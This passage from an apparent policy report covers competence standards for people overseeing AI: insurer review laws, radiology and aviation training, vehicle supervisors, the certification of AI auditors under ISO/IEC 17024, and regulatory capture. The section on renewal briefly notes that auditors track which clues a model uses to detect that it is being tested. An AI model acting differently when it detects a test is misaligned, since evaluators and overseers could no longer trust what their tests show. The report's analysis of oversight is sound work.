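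Doctors' organisations had a large part in both laws. The California Medical Association sponsored the earlier one, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California's "Physicians Make Decisions Act" Regulates the Use of AI*. The Washington State Medical Association developed the other with the state's hospital association and a surgeons' group (WSMA, 2026). Doctors make the requests that insurers refuse, and they were concerned that a machine would refuse care without a clinician considering the patient. Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored the Washington bill, argued that only physicians should deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). Her argument is about responsibility and doesn't depend on the physician knowing anything about software.

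The restriction doesn't apply to approvals. Washington lets algorithms approve requests, and California lets an insurer's ordinary staff do so. This is reasonable if the main danger is a patient going without treatment, although a wrong approval can also lead to an operation the patient didn't need.

An existing professional licence shows that reviewers know their field, but not that they understand the AI system. Both states require insurers to review their tools' performance periodically, but the AI provisions don't require the reviewing physician to know anything about the tool. If the tool reads only the last two years of a patient's records, a physician who doesn't know that has no particular reason to look for the operation three years ago that explains the request. The statutes require the physician to consider the patient's history, but the physician may mistake the tool's summary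 for the full history. A state could close much of this gap by requiring insurers to tell reviewers which records the tool reads and where it has made mistakes before.

The method is spreading anyway, because it uses examinations, registers and disciplinary bodies that already exist. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven states that limited insurers' use of AI that year, including Alabama, which bars coverage decisions made solely by AI. Another California bill, as amended in July 2026, would require hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when software informs their patients' care, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill's sponsor is the California Nurses Association, whose members would often be the ones disagreeing with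 the software.

### Adding AI training to an existing profession

Radiologists have gone further than insurers' physicians in specifying what members of their profession should know about AI. In 2025, four American societies representing radiologists, medical physicists and imaging-informatics specialists published a joint syllabus. It groups the competencies by whether people use AI, buy it, advise its developers or build it. A radiologist who only uses an AI tool that reads scans doesn't have to learn how to train one, while a head of department who buys the tool has to learn more about comparing products.

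A syllabus is a sensible remedy for specialists who read scans well but misjudge the AI software, because they lack knowledge that the profession's existing training programmes can teach. But a syllabus only lists what to teach and does not certify anyone. It also has to cover AI in radiology as a whole, so a hospital must still add information about the particular product it uses.

Aviation has a better-developed answer to that last problem. To fly a large aircraft, a pilot needs a licence and a type rating, which is a separate qualification for that type of aircraft. Moving to a significantly different variant requires further training. An equivalent for the scan reader would be a short module with an exam for each product, taken on top of a radiologist's existing qualification.

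The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes AI systems that assist a person from those that work with a person as a team. It divides the second group into systems that help users reach their own goals and systems that work jointly with users towards a shared goal. Under the paper's guidance, organisations seeking approval of AI systems should, among other things, adapt training to AI and ensure that users' licences and certificates take account of it.

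The distinction between assisting and teaming is useful to anyone writing a standard. A pilot needs to judge a route that the software suggests, but a pilot who works out the route jointly with the software also has to keep track of which of them is doing what and notice when the software has changed the plan. EASA is concerned here with the loss of that shared understanding, which knowledge of flying alone doesn't prevent.

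AI products change faster than the professions that use them, so the people who oversee them need retraining when the product changes as well as on a fixed schedule. AESIA's plan for the insulin pump has doctors and technicians train and undergo continuous evaluation, with special attention whenever a release changes the data or the model. One of its examples is an update that alters the timing of doses. A doctor who still remembers the old pattern might then override correct proposals, which is a failure of competence.

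### Creating a new role: vehicles, ships and face recognition

Some jobs, most clearly the supervision of driverless vehicles, have no existing profession to build on. A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act created the technical supervisor, a person outside the vehicle who can deactivate it and accept or refuse manoeuvres it proposes, such as breaking a traffic rule when that is the only way past a broken-down lorry. The supervisor also responds to the vehicle's warnings about its condition and contacts the passengers if it stops. The law does not require the supervisor to watch every vehicle continuously.

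As first issued, the government's 2022 ordinance required a technical supervisor to have a driving licence and a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, vehicle or electrical engineering. Manufacturers have to offer training in the vehicle's functions and the supervisor's tasks. Together, these requirements cover both the field and the system, though the engineering qualification is an odd fit. It would help a supervisor interpret a fault message, but it doesn't test the ability to judge within seconds whether a bus can safely pass a lorry, which is closer to driving or railway signalling.

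The German supervisor's role is designed for cases where the vehicle detects that it is stuck. The draft European oversight standard calls this kind of supervision alert-triggered intervention and lists it alongside continuous monitoring and retrospective review. The supervisor's skill matters only after an alert. If the vehicle misreads a situation and raises no alert, even a highly competent supervisor will not learn of the error until afterwards. The competence standard for this role should therefore be modest about what a supervisor can prevent, and the vehicle's safety case has to address errors that raise no alert.

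Germany treats remote driving as a separate job from supervising self-driving vehicles. Under an ordinance in force since December 2025, a remote driver steers from a control station and is legally the vehicle's driver. The main new hazards are video delay and a lost connection, so training has to cover the remote equipment and its failures as well as driving on the road. Being qualified to approve manoeuvres a few times an hour does not show that someone can steer by video link, or vice versa.

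In shipping, countries first have to settle the legal status of people who operate ships from shore. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, finished a review in 2021 of how its treaties apply to autonomous ships. The review left open whether a remote operator counts as a seafarer and who carries the master's responsibilities. The answers determine which competence rules apply, because the IMO's convention on seafarers' training covers people serving on board. The risk is a ship that nobody clearly commands, or one whose operator ashore can't feel the vessel roll or hear the engine change. Member states have chosen to write a voluntary code for these ships first and a binding one later.

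The EU has created a smaller role by requiring at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from face recognition or other remote biometric identification. The draft European standard has a clause on these reviewers' competency and another on mechanisms to keep them independent of each other. For other overseers, its contents list includes a clause on training material but no equivalent clause on competency.

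The independence clause matters as much as the competency clause. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 1 false match in 10. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm about 1 in 100. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and follows it, the rate rises to 1 in 10. Even when the reviewers are carefully separated, the actual rate will fall somewhere in between, because a blurred photograph misleads both of them in the same way. A competence standard for individual reviewers doesn't address these shared errors, so the writer also has to specify the review procedure.

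### A standard for a recruiter

None of these methods fits recruiters neatly. Most hold no licence, they have no common professional syllabus to extend, and overseeing a hiring tool is usually too small a part of their job to be a good basis for a new occupation. An employer can still give them a short standard for that part of the work. The tables in the IMO's training convention are a good format, since they set out each competence, the knowledge and skill behind it, the methods for demonstrating it, and the criteria for judging the result. For AI, it helps to split the knowledge column in two.

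| Competence | Knowledge of recruiting | Knowledge of the tool | Demonstration | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds suitable applicants whom the tool ranks too low | What the vacancy requires, and which experience can replace a listed qualification | What the score compares, and which CV layouts the tool misreads | Reviews 40 ranked applications in an hour, 6 of them ranked too low by mistake | Finds at least 5 of the 6 and wrongly promotes no more than 3 others |
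| Reverses a rejection | When a rejection becomes final for the applicant | Which messages the tool sends automatically, and where it records changes | Restores an applicant who has already received a rejection email | Applicant is back in the process, has an explanation, and the reason is on file |
| Refers a repeated fault | Which differences between applicants the law forbids employers to act on | What the tool logs, and who can suspend it | Examines a month of their own overrides | Reports the pattern to the right person without claiming to have proved bias |

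The figures are invented, and an employer should try them on its best recruiters before applying them to anyone else. The third row has the recruiter help find bias that one shortlist can't reveal. Forty overrides in favour of women with career breaks give an auditor reason to check whether the tool marks such women down, though the recruiter's own preference could also explain them.

When the employer replaces the tool, the tool column needs rewriting but the recruiting column stays the same. The demonstrations also need new material, since the new software will misread different CVs. A recruiter who moves to another company that uses the same tool mainly has to learn what the new vacancies require.

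## Examining, certifying and recertifying a person

An employer that writes its own standard for recruiters can judge them by watching them work, but a certification body has to convince people who will never see the candidate at work. ISO/IEC 17024 sets the rules for these bodies. Its third edition, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the 2012 edition in March. It keeps the structure of the 2025 draft but changes some of the wording, so anyone building a scheme should check the draft's rules against the final text.

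### Application and training

Suppose a data analyst wants a certificate in auditing recruitment tools. Under ISO's draft, the certification body must publish the certificate's scope, prerequisites, assessment process and renewal rules, so the analyst can see what is involved before paying. The analyst then applies for a particular scope and provides evidence of any prerequisites. The analyst can also ask for adjustments, for example because of a disability, and the body must make reasonable ones as long as the exam remains valid and fair. The body may not reserve the certificate for members of an association.

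The draft requires a job analysis, which identifies the tasks in the role and the competence each one needs. Both the prerequisites and the exam have to match that analysis. A scheme for bias auditors, for example, shouldn't require an accountancy qualification if it makes no difference to any task in the audit.

Many candidates take a course first, often from an organisation connected to the certifier. The draft treats this connection as a threat to impartiality that the certifier must document and control. The certifier may not suggest that its own course makes the certificate easier or cheaper to get, or require that course if an equivalent exists elsewhere.

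The draft lets trainers examine their own trainees if the certification body can show how it controls the conflict of interest. Anastasopoulos (2026), in *The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, a presentation for the accreditation company PJLA, describes this as a move from a rule to a matter of evidence. It suits a small field, where the only people able to examine a bias auditor may be those who teach the subject. But a trainer who knows the questions can drill trainees in the answers, and the certification body may never find out. Having someone else write the questions would remove most of that risk. The draft does not allow anyone who trained or examined the candidate to take part in the final decision.

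### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark of 70 per cent on the analyst's exam means little unless we know how hard the questions are. Many examiners set the pass mark using a method that William Angoff, an American testing specialist, described in 1971. A panel of experts agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who is only just competent to do the job. For every question, each expert then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score that expert expects from the borderline candidate, and the average of these scores across the panel is the pass mark.

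Here are invented estimates for a five-question paper on recruitment audits.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define a selection rate | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Choose which data to request | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Explain why the combined total misleads | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Judge whether a small sample proves anything | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
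| Word a finding when data are missing | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Expected score | 3.80 | 3.50 | 3.20 | 3.50 |

The pass mark is 3.5 out of 5, or 70 per cent, which would be 56 on an 80-question paper of the same difficulty. If the body replaced the question about combined totals with one that a borderline candidate would get right nine times in ten, the pass mark would rise to 3.9. Candidates who sit an easier paper need more right answers, which helps a body meet the draft's requirement that results be comparable from one exam to the next.

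The judges in the table disagree widely. On 80 questions, judge A alone would set the pass mark at about 61 and judge C at about 51, so everyone who scores in between would pass or fail depending on who sat on the panel. Certification bodies usually reduce the disagreement by having judges discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did on each question, and revise. A larger panel also helps.

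A shared misconception about the borderline candidate is harder to fix. AI auditing is so new that the experts may have met few auditors who are only just competent, and a panel of machine-learning engineers would probably picture someone quite different than a panel of management auditors would. The method also can't make up for bad questions, because it only determines how many questions a candidate must get right.

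### What a pass is worth to a buyer

Even with a well-chosen pass mark, some incompetent people pass and some competent ones fail. Suppose 120 of 200 candidates are competent, and the exam passes 90 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the rest.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Not competent | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

Of the 132 people who pass, 108 are competent, or 82 per cent. Among the original 200, 60 per cent were competent, so the certificate helps a buyer choose an auditor, but nearly one holder in five is still not competent.

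That figure depends on who takes the exam as well as the exam itself. If only 40 of the 200 candidates were competent, the same exam would pass 36 of them and 48 of the 160 others, so most certificate holders would be incompetent. This is the best argument for prerequisites, provided they keep out more incompetent people than competent ones.

Resits also make the certificate weaker evidence of competence. If everyone could try three times and each attempt were independent, about 66 per cent of the incompetent candidates would pass, along with nearly all the competent ones. Only 70 per cent of holders would then be competent. With unlimited attempts everybody would pass, and the share of competent holders would fall to 60 per cent, the same as among all candidates. Some people do learn enough between attempts to become competent, which is a good reason to allow resits but require a waiting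 period.

A body that wants its certificates to be more reliable should concentrate on reducing false passes. If it cut the pass rate of incompetent candidates from 30 to 10 per cent, the share of certificate holders who are competent would rise from 82 to 93 per cent. If it instead passed every competent candidate, the share would rise only to 83 per cent. A higher pass mark reduces false passes but also fails more competent candidates, so it is better to use an exam that distinguishes the two groups more accurately.

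### What different exams can detect

| Exam | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice paper | Ignorance of law, terms and methods | Whether the candidate would think to ask the question |
| Case work | Poor choice of data, wrong calculations, conclusions the evidence doesn't support | How the candidate handles an evasive client |
| Supervised audit | Weak interviewing, giving up too soon | Faults that the supervisor doesn't notice either |
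| Seeded-fault test | How many planted errors the candidate misses, and how many false alarms they raise | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |

Multiple-choice papers are cheap to mark, assess every candidate in the same way and can cover a whole syllabus in an afternoon. But candidates who are asked which of four explanations fits a gap in selection rates don't have to notice the gap themselves. Guessing also raises scores more than it may seem. On an 80-question paper with four options per question and a pass mark of 70 per cent, someone who knows 48 answers and guesses the other 32 will on average get 8 of those right, which brings the score to the pass mark of 56. A person who knows 60 per cent of the material therefore passes more often than not.

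In case work, the analyst might receive employer B's raw data and have to notice that the tool shortlists women for driving jobs at half the men's rate. Marking takes judgement, and two examiners may score the same report differently, so the draft requires the body to monitor how reliable and fair its examiners are. An exam also has room for only a few cases, so a candidate may be lucky in the ones that come up. An unsupervised candidate could also give the data to a language model and submit its answer. The body can forbid this and supervise the exam, or allow it, as an employer might, and question the candidate about the result afterwards.

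Supervised audits come closest to the real job. They are the only exam of the four in which a client may really stall when asked for the training data, so the examiner can see whether the candidate gives up. But they take days of a senior auditor's time, and each candidate faces a different audit, so one who happens to audit a sound tool is not tested on finding faults.

In a seeded-fault test, the examiner plants the errors and knows where each one is, so what there is to find is not left to chance. A test with more faults distinguishes better between strong and weak auditors. If a test has 10 faults and a pass mark of 8, an auditor who normally finds 90 per cent of faults will pass 93 per cent of the time, and one who finds 60 per cent will pass 17 per cent of the time. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 16, those chances are 96 and 5 per cent. Judges can use the Angoff method here too,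 estimating how likely a borderline candidate is to find each fault.

Candidates in these tests know that faults have been planted, so they look harder than they might in a routine audit. The examiner should include some files without faults to count false alarms. Past candidates may also tell others what to look for. The draft lists reusing exam material as a security threat, so the certification body has to keep planting new faults, which is expensive.

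A certifying body can save money by using a written paper to decide who takes the practical test. Suppose the 132 people who passed the earlier exam go on to the ten-fault test, where the competent ones find 90 per cent of faults and the others 60 per cent. About 100 competent people and 4 others will pass both, so 96 per cent of certificate holders will be competent, although 20 competent candidates will have failed one of the exams. The calculation assumes that errors in the two exams are unrelated. They are probably somewhat related, because someone who is good at exams has an advantage in both.

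The practical test matters even more for overseers than for auditors, because a set of scans with planted errors is a fair sample of a radiologist's work, while a file with planted errors covers only one part of an audit.

### Decisions and appeals

If the analyst passes, the certificate must show what it covers, which scheme it falls under and when it expires. Anyone can ask the body whether the certificate is current, but the draft doesn't require a public list of holders. A job applicant who wants to check on the auditor of a recruitment tool therefore needs to know the auditor's name.

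An analyst who fails can appeal. People who had no part in the original decision must make or approve the ruling, and the body may not hold the appeal against the candidate. However, the body runs its own appeals, and the clause doesn't require an outside arbitrator or give the candidate a right to see the marked paper. That matters little for a multiple-choice exam, where candidates can usually dispute only a faulty question. In case work, an appeal can depend on an examiner's judgement, so the body should keep the examiner's reasons. The draft does require records that let someone trace how the body reached its decision.

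### When the certifier uses AI

Certification bodies increasingly use AI systems that they have to oversee. Anastasopoulos lists automatic scoring, face recognition, remote monitoring, writing questions and spotting patterns that suggest cheating as uses. Clause 6.5 of the new edition covers all of these. The draft clause requires the body to validate the AI's results with subject experts, provide human oversight, ensure that the staff who provide it are competent, and show that its use of AI is valid, reliable and fair. Candidates who interact with an AI system have to acknowledge that they know about it, and the body must publish the extent of its AI use. The final edition allows AI to invigilate exams, subject to the same requirements.

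This puts the certifier in much the same position as a hospital with a scan reader. If software gives the analyst's written case a failing mark, an examiner who reviews the result may simply accept it. The certifier can estimate how often this happens by having examiners mark a sample of papers without seeing the software's scores and comparing the results. Anastasopoulos also expects that no certification decision will rest on AI alone, but a reviewer who always agrees with the software provides no independent check.

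Melconian (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, argues that certification bodies are accountable for AI in products they buy as well as in systems they build. Melconian's firm sells AI integration to credentialing bodies and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the draft standard also makes a body fully responsible for services it outsources. Melconian adds that some uses of AI in assessment will count as high-risk under the EU AI Act from December 2027. A certifier that uses AI in these ways might then need competent people to oversee the software under Article 26.

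Accredited bodies have until 27 March 2029 to switch to the new edition, according to IAS (2026), an American accreditation body. Melconian reports that ANAB, the US national accreditation board, will assess its certification bodies against the new edition between October 2027 and September 2028. Until a body has switched, its accreditation is not evidence that it meets the clause on AI.

### Credentials on sale

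ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, sells a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. PECB, a commercial certification body, sells one for lead auditors of AI management systems and publishes the credential's rules in its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*. The table compares the two credentials.

| | ISACA, Advanced in AI Audit | PECB, ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Besides the exam | An active designation from a set list, such as ISACA's own for IT auditors or certain accountancy titles | Five years' work, two of them in AI management; 300 hours of auditing; two references |
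| Exam | 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours | 80 multiple-choice questions in three hours |
| Pass mark | 450 on a scale that ends at 800 | 70 per cent |
| Renewal | Every three years, with 10 hours of AI education a year | Every three years, with 90 hours of audits, training or study, plus fees |
| Accreditation | None mentioned in its guides for applicants | UKAS, since August 2026 |

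The figure for ISACA's pass mark comes from *What Is AAIA*, a guide by the training company Training Camp. ISACA converts raw marks to a common scale, so the pass mark doesn't mean that candidates need 56 per cent of the answers right. PECB's pass mark is 70 per cent for both its auditor exam and its exam for people who set up AI management systems. If judges rated each question to set the pass marks, the two exams would be unlikely to have the same round figure, unless PECB chooses its questions to fit.

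ISACA requires candidates to hold a designation from its list, so they already have a professional background in auditing or accountancy. This should raise the share of competent people among those who sit the exam, but it excludes machine-learning engineers who audit models for a living and have no such designation. PECB accepts these engineers if their CVs show 300 hours of auditing and their references check out. Its list of qualifying audit activities doesn't mention AI, so the hours could apparently come from audits of something else.

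PECB's exam content is more worrying for anyone who wants a recruitment tool tested. Only 12 of the 80 questions cover the fundamentals of AI, and the scheme sets no minimum score for each topic. A candidate could get all 12 wrong and still pass by answering 56 of the other 68 correctly. None of the competencies in the auditor scheme mentions bias in an AI system's output, and none requires the candidate to run a system. This is defensible for a certificate in auditing management systems, but the certificate would be a poor reason to hire someone for a bias audit.

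Certiprof's certificate for lead auditors has a less thorough exam. Certiprof describes it as 40 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes and presents it as evidence that holders can cross-examine technical datasets, although candidates don't do this in the exam. Its press release also describes successful candidates as obtaining accreditation, which is for certification bodies.

The AI governance credential from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, is for people who help organisations govern AI. Training Camp's *What Is AIGP* lists no prerequisites for it. The credential may be useful evidence that an adviser knows the vocabulary and the law, but it is not an auditor's certificate. Buyers should check its accreditation separately, because IAPP lists four of its privacy credentials as accredited by ANAB, but not the AI credential.

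### Whether the UK's finding still holds

PECB (2026) announced that UKAS had extended PECB's accreditation to the lead auditor and lead implementer certificates on 18 August 2026, and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), issued on 3 November, lists both. The UK government's September 2025 finding that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates in AI assurance is therefore out of date.

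The finding, read literally, may have been wrong from the start. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2023) shows that PECB was already accredited to issue certificates in information security and quality management, and PECB released its first ISO/IEC 42001 scheme in December 2024. The government was right if it meant that UKAS had accredited no certificate in AI assurance. UKAS accredits named certificates, so a buyer should check that the schedule lists the certificate, not just the company.

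PECB describes its accreditation as covering people who implement and audit "AI systems", but the accreditation schedule lists certificates in AI management, a narrower field. In the statement PECB quotes, UKAS vouches only for how PECB runs its schemes.

ANAB has accredited equivalent certificates from TRECCERT, and international recognition arrangements let buyers in other countries rely on that accreditation. TRECCERT sells the certificates for a standard price of €699, with a remotely supervised online exam.

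Accreditation bodies can suspend a certifier's accreditation, a check that unaccredited sellers of AI certificates do not face. In July 2026, UKAS suspended the accreditation of TWI Certification, which certifies welding inspectors. TWI Certification told customers in *Temporary Suspension of ISO / IEC 17024 UKAS Accreditation* (2026) that certification decisions would be on hold during the suspension. UKAS lifted the suspension on 21 August, according to TWI Certification's *Important* (2026).

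### Renewal

ISO's draft requires recertification to confirm that the holder is still competent. The certification body has to consider methods such as a new exam, on-site assessment, interviews and work records. According to a note, the holder's own declaration is not an impartial assessment.

Current AI credentials rely mostly on hours of work and study. PECB asks for contacts who can confirm the holder's audit work, but private study also counts towards the required 90 hours, and the scheme sets no minimum number of auditing hours. According to *Certification*, an entry in the US occupational database O*NET OnLine, holders of ISACA's credential renew it through continuing education, not re-examination. Hours of study are better than nothing, but they don't show what the holder learned.

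ISACA's rules also allow a long gap between passing the exam and starting the required yearly education in AI. According to *How to get AAIA certified*, candidates have five years after passing to apply, and the education requirement starts in the calendar year after certification. Someone could pass in December 2026, apply in November 2031 and need no AI education until 2032. The auditor would need to hold another current designation when applying, but keeping that designation may not require any study of AI.

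Three or five years is a long time for a certificate to last in this field. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks that leading AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held, that task length would grow roughly a thousandfold over the life of a three-year certificate and about tenfold over a one-year certificate.

These figures measure what models can do, not how fast auditors' knowledge goes out of date. Auditors will calculate selection rates the same way in 2029, and they will still need to ask for the tool's raw output. But an auditor who learned in 2026 which tasks a hiring agent can't perform, or which clues a model uses to detect a test, could be badly wrong a year later. Frontier evaluators rely on such knowledge more than recruitment auditors do, so the two groups shouldn't have the same renewal interval.

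The draft supports setting the interval by the job, since it requires a certification body to consider changes in technology and regulation, the maturity of the field and the risk from an incompetent holder. For recruitment auditors, a full practical exam every three years and a short test each year on new kinds of fault would be reasonable. Frontier evaluators might need the short test every six months, though even then the trend would allow a threefold increase between tests. Nobody has established that these are the right intervals. A body could check them by giving current holders a fresh seeded-fault test at different times after certification and seeing when scores begin to drop.

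Some changes should prompt a check on certificate holders before their next scheduled test. For example, the Omnibus changed the start date of the EU's high-risk rules in July 2026, so someone who qualified that spring would have learned the old date. When a change to a scheme's requirements calls for further assessment, the draft requires the certification body to publish how it will check existing holders, and the body can check them before their certificates expire.

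### Suspension and withdrawal

Certification bodies can also act against a holder before the certificate expires. The draft lets scheme owners include surveillance, meaning periodic checks on a holder's performance, but doesn't require it. Without surveillance, the body depends on complaints, which anyone may make. PECB can suspend a holder while it investigates serious complaints, or for misusing its logo. Holders who fall behind on their hours or fees get a 12-month suspension, and PECB may revoke the certificate if they haven't caught up by the end of it. It can also revoke a certificate for breaches of its code of ethics or for false information about what the certificate covers. The listed grounds don't specifically include poor auditing, but a general clause lets PECB act for any reason it considers appropriate.

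The draft gives certification bodies the less drastic option of reducing a certificate's scope. An auditor who can no longer test language models could keep a certificate for older scoring tools. PECB doesn't offer this at renewal, so its certificate holders must meet all the requirements or face suspension.

Once a body withdraws a certificate, the former holder must stop claiming to be certified. The draft's rules on withdrawal don't require the body to notify past clients, so an employer that relied on the auditor's report will probably learn of the withdrawal only by asking.

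## Choosing who writes the standard and guarding against capture

The scheme owner sets the exam, the pass mark and the renewal rules, and ISO's draft does not specify who the owner should be. A government could write the competence standard for AI auditors itself. More often it asks people from the trade, who know the work and usually stand to gain or lose from what they write.

### Why regulators delegate

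Whoever writes a seeded-fault test for recruitment auditors has to know how real hiring tools go wrong and which faults a competent auditor would find. Most people with this knowledge build the tools, audit them or train the auditors. A civil servant could learn it in a couple of years, but could then earn far more at an audit firm.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes the usual solution. In this model, a regulator that wants to influence a target, such as the maker of a hiring tool, works through an intermediary with expertise, staff or public trust that the regulator lacks. AI auditing can have three intermediaries in a row: the committee that writes the competence standard, the body that certifies people against it, and the auditor who holds the certificate. The target can win over any of them. An intermediary can also win over the regulator,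 which may no longer be able to judge the advice it depends on.

A regulator can lower the risk of capture by letting the committee draft the standard and keeping the final decision itself, but only if it employs a few people who can tell when a clause is wrong.

### How interested parties win

Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and usually get rules that benefit them. The state can subsidise an industry, restrict substitutes, help to fix prices and keep newcomers out, as it does through occupational licensing, one of the article's main examples.

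The theory depends on who finds it worthwhile to take part. Suppose a licensing rule raises the price of an AI audit by £2,000, and 10,000 companies buy one each year. Together they lose £20 million a year, but none of them will send a lawyer to a two-year committee over £2,000. If 200 licensed audit firms share the £20 million, each gains £100,000 a year, which easily pays for a lawyer. The firms don't need to bribe or deceive anyone, because no one else will be on the committee.

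The regulated industry doesn't always get its way, because organised customers can shape a rule too. Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s and found that they were higher where farming relied more on lorries. Hospitals that buy a lot of audits might influence the standards for auditors in the same way.

Büthe and Mattli examined private rule-making in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), including the work of ISO and the body that writes international accounting standards. They found that it is political even when participants describe the questions as technical. Those who learn early what is being proposed and agree on a position beforehand have more influence, which helped European countries with well-coordinated national standards bodies more than the United States, whose standards system is fragmented. A patients' charity that first sees a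 competence standard at the public comment stage has a similar disadvantage, because the committee has already settled the scope and definitions, and changing either would mean rewriting the rest.

### Four interests and the traces they leave

Four groups have an obvious stake in a competence standard for AI auditors. Each would prefer different clauses, so a reader can look for signs of their influence in the text, though every sign also has an innocent explanation.

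| Group | What it wants | Trace in the text | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Light audits | Auditors need only know how to review documents; the auditee sets the scope; an audit brings legal protection | Code and training data are confidential, and testing is expensive |
| Incumbent auditors | Barriers to entry | Long experience that only existing firms can provide; exemptions for people already in the trade | Experienced people make fewer mistakes |
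| Credential sellers | Volume | Broad scope, few prerequisites, cheap exams, easy resits, renewal by fee | The field is short of people |
| Allied professions | Acceptance of their existing licence | Holders of a named licence count as competent; complaints about them go to their own board | They already follow strict rules, and a second set would be wasteful |

Some of these interests conflict. Incumbents want few entrants, while certificate sellers want many. A standard can satisfy both by combining a long experience requirement with an easy exam. The experience requirement keeps newcomers out, and insiders all buy the certificate because the exam is easy.

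Groups also don't always want what the table predicts. An Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calling for compulsory tests of the largest models by qualified third parties, with the power to block a release. Anthropic proposed that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer and should publish their reviews. Amodei's proposal would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small rivals, so it doesn't look like an attempt to burden them with rules they can't afford.

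A drafter's interest in a clause is a reason to check it, but does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss set a demanding test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser should be able to state what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to bring this about. For a competence standard, the accuser could begin by asking whether the clause helps to keep incompetent auditors out. If a prerequisite excludes engineers who do as well as accountants on a seeded-fault test, it does not serve the public interest, whatever its author intended. Proving that somebody pushed for it requires records of who proposed what.

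### The UK consortium

The UK government launched its AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, in June 2026, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* reports. According to BCS, the founding members also include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. The two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall, are both fellows of BCS, as is the chair, Emma McGuigan.

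At least four of the six organisations could earn money from a formal scheme. BCS already sells professional certificates, the Chartered Quality Institute runs a register of certified auditors, UKAS charges for accreditation, and the British Standards Institution certifies organisations and sells copies of ISO/IEC 42006. The Ada Lovelace Institute would gain little from selling credentials. No founding member specifically represents patients, workers or job applicants.

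AI developers are not founding members but take part through the industry advisory group. techUK says it will represent the companies that build, buy and deploy AI, and wants their knowledge to inform all the consortium's work. Buyers and developers can want different things from an audit, so a single industry view may hide disagreements the consortium needs to know about.

The consortium's fifth workstream will consider whether the profession needs certification or registration, and how internal assurance should relate to third-party assurance. This means a group led by a seller of certificates will advise on whether the country needs them. BCS argues that professional bodies set and maintain standards, keep members up to date and bring together experts from several fields. techUK adds that practitioners have no agreed framework or professional body and are mostly working things out for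 themselves. Both points are reasonable, but they don't settle who should sell the exam.

The consortium's first-year work is due by about June 2027. Readers could then check whether the register requires membership of a professional body, whether it involves a test, and whether existing BCS certificates satisfy the skills framework. If they do, that alone wouldn't prove capture, since BCS may have written good certificates, but the consortium should explain why other certificates don't.

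### How SB 813 changed between drafts

California's SB 813 has a much fuller public record. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, sponsored it. The bill originally concerned how long occupational therapists must keep records, but its author replaced the whole text. The versions that CalMatters publishes and the legislature's analyses show how the AI bill developed.

| Version | Who would choose the verifiers | Where the standards would come from | What certification or an audit would do in court |
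|---|---|---|---|
| First AI draft, 2025 | Attorney General | Each verifier's own plan | Give the developer a defence to liability |
| By July 2025 | Attorney General | Each verifier's own plan | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut |
| January 2026 | A state AI commission | Each verifier, with the commission comparing their standards | No special effect |
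| June 2026 | The state, using a seven-member commission's criteria | The commission | No special effect |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Existing standards that the agency identifies | Count as relevant but not conclusive |

The legal benefit for developers shrank and then returned in a much weaker form. The original defence could have ended a patient's lawsuit against the maker of a scan reader. Under the presumption, the patient would instead have had to prove that the maker of a certified product was careless. If developers had captured the bill, the text should have become more favourable to them.

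The list of opponents doesn't suggest capture by developers either. In January 2026, a Senate floor analysis listed the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet as opponents, alongside the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Children's Advocacy Institute. TechNet complained that the framework lacked clear incentives, and by then the bill no longer included the presumption. The Consumer Attorneys of California also opposed the bill. The group's members represent injured people, so they had a professional interest in keeping injury cases winnable.

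Fathom kept its central idea, that the state should designate private verifiers. An organisation founded around an idea has an interest in seeing it become law, even if it never sells an audit. Fathom defended the idea by arguing that verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules, and it pointed to American financial reporting standards, the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and LEED, a certificate for green buildings. NIST is a federal agency, while private organisations write the other two, so these examples show that several arrangements can work but not which one suits AI.

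The enacted text lets the agency consider existing standards written by companies that develop or deploy AI. A developer could therefore help write a standard, pay for an audit against it and present the result to a jury. The agency can prevent this by asking who wrote each standard and whether it includes any test that the writer's own products might fail.

### The accountants' clause in AB 1405

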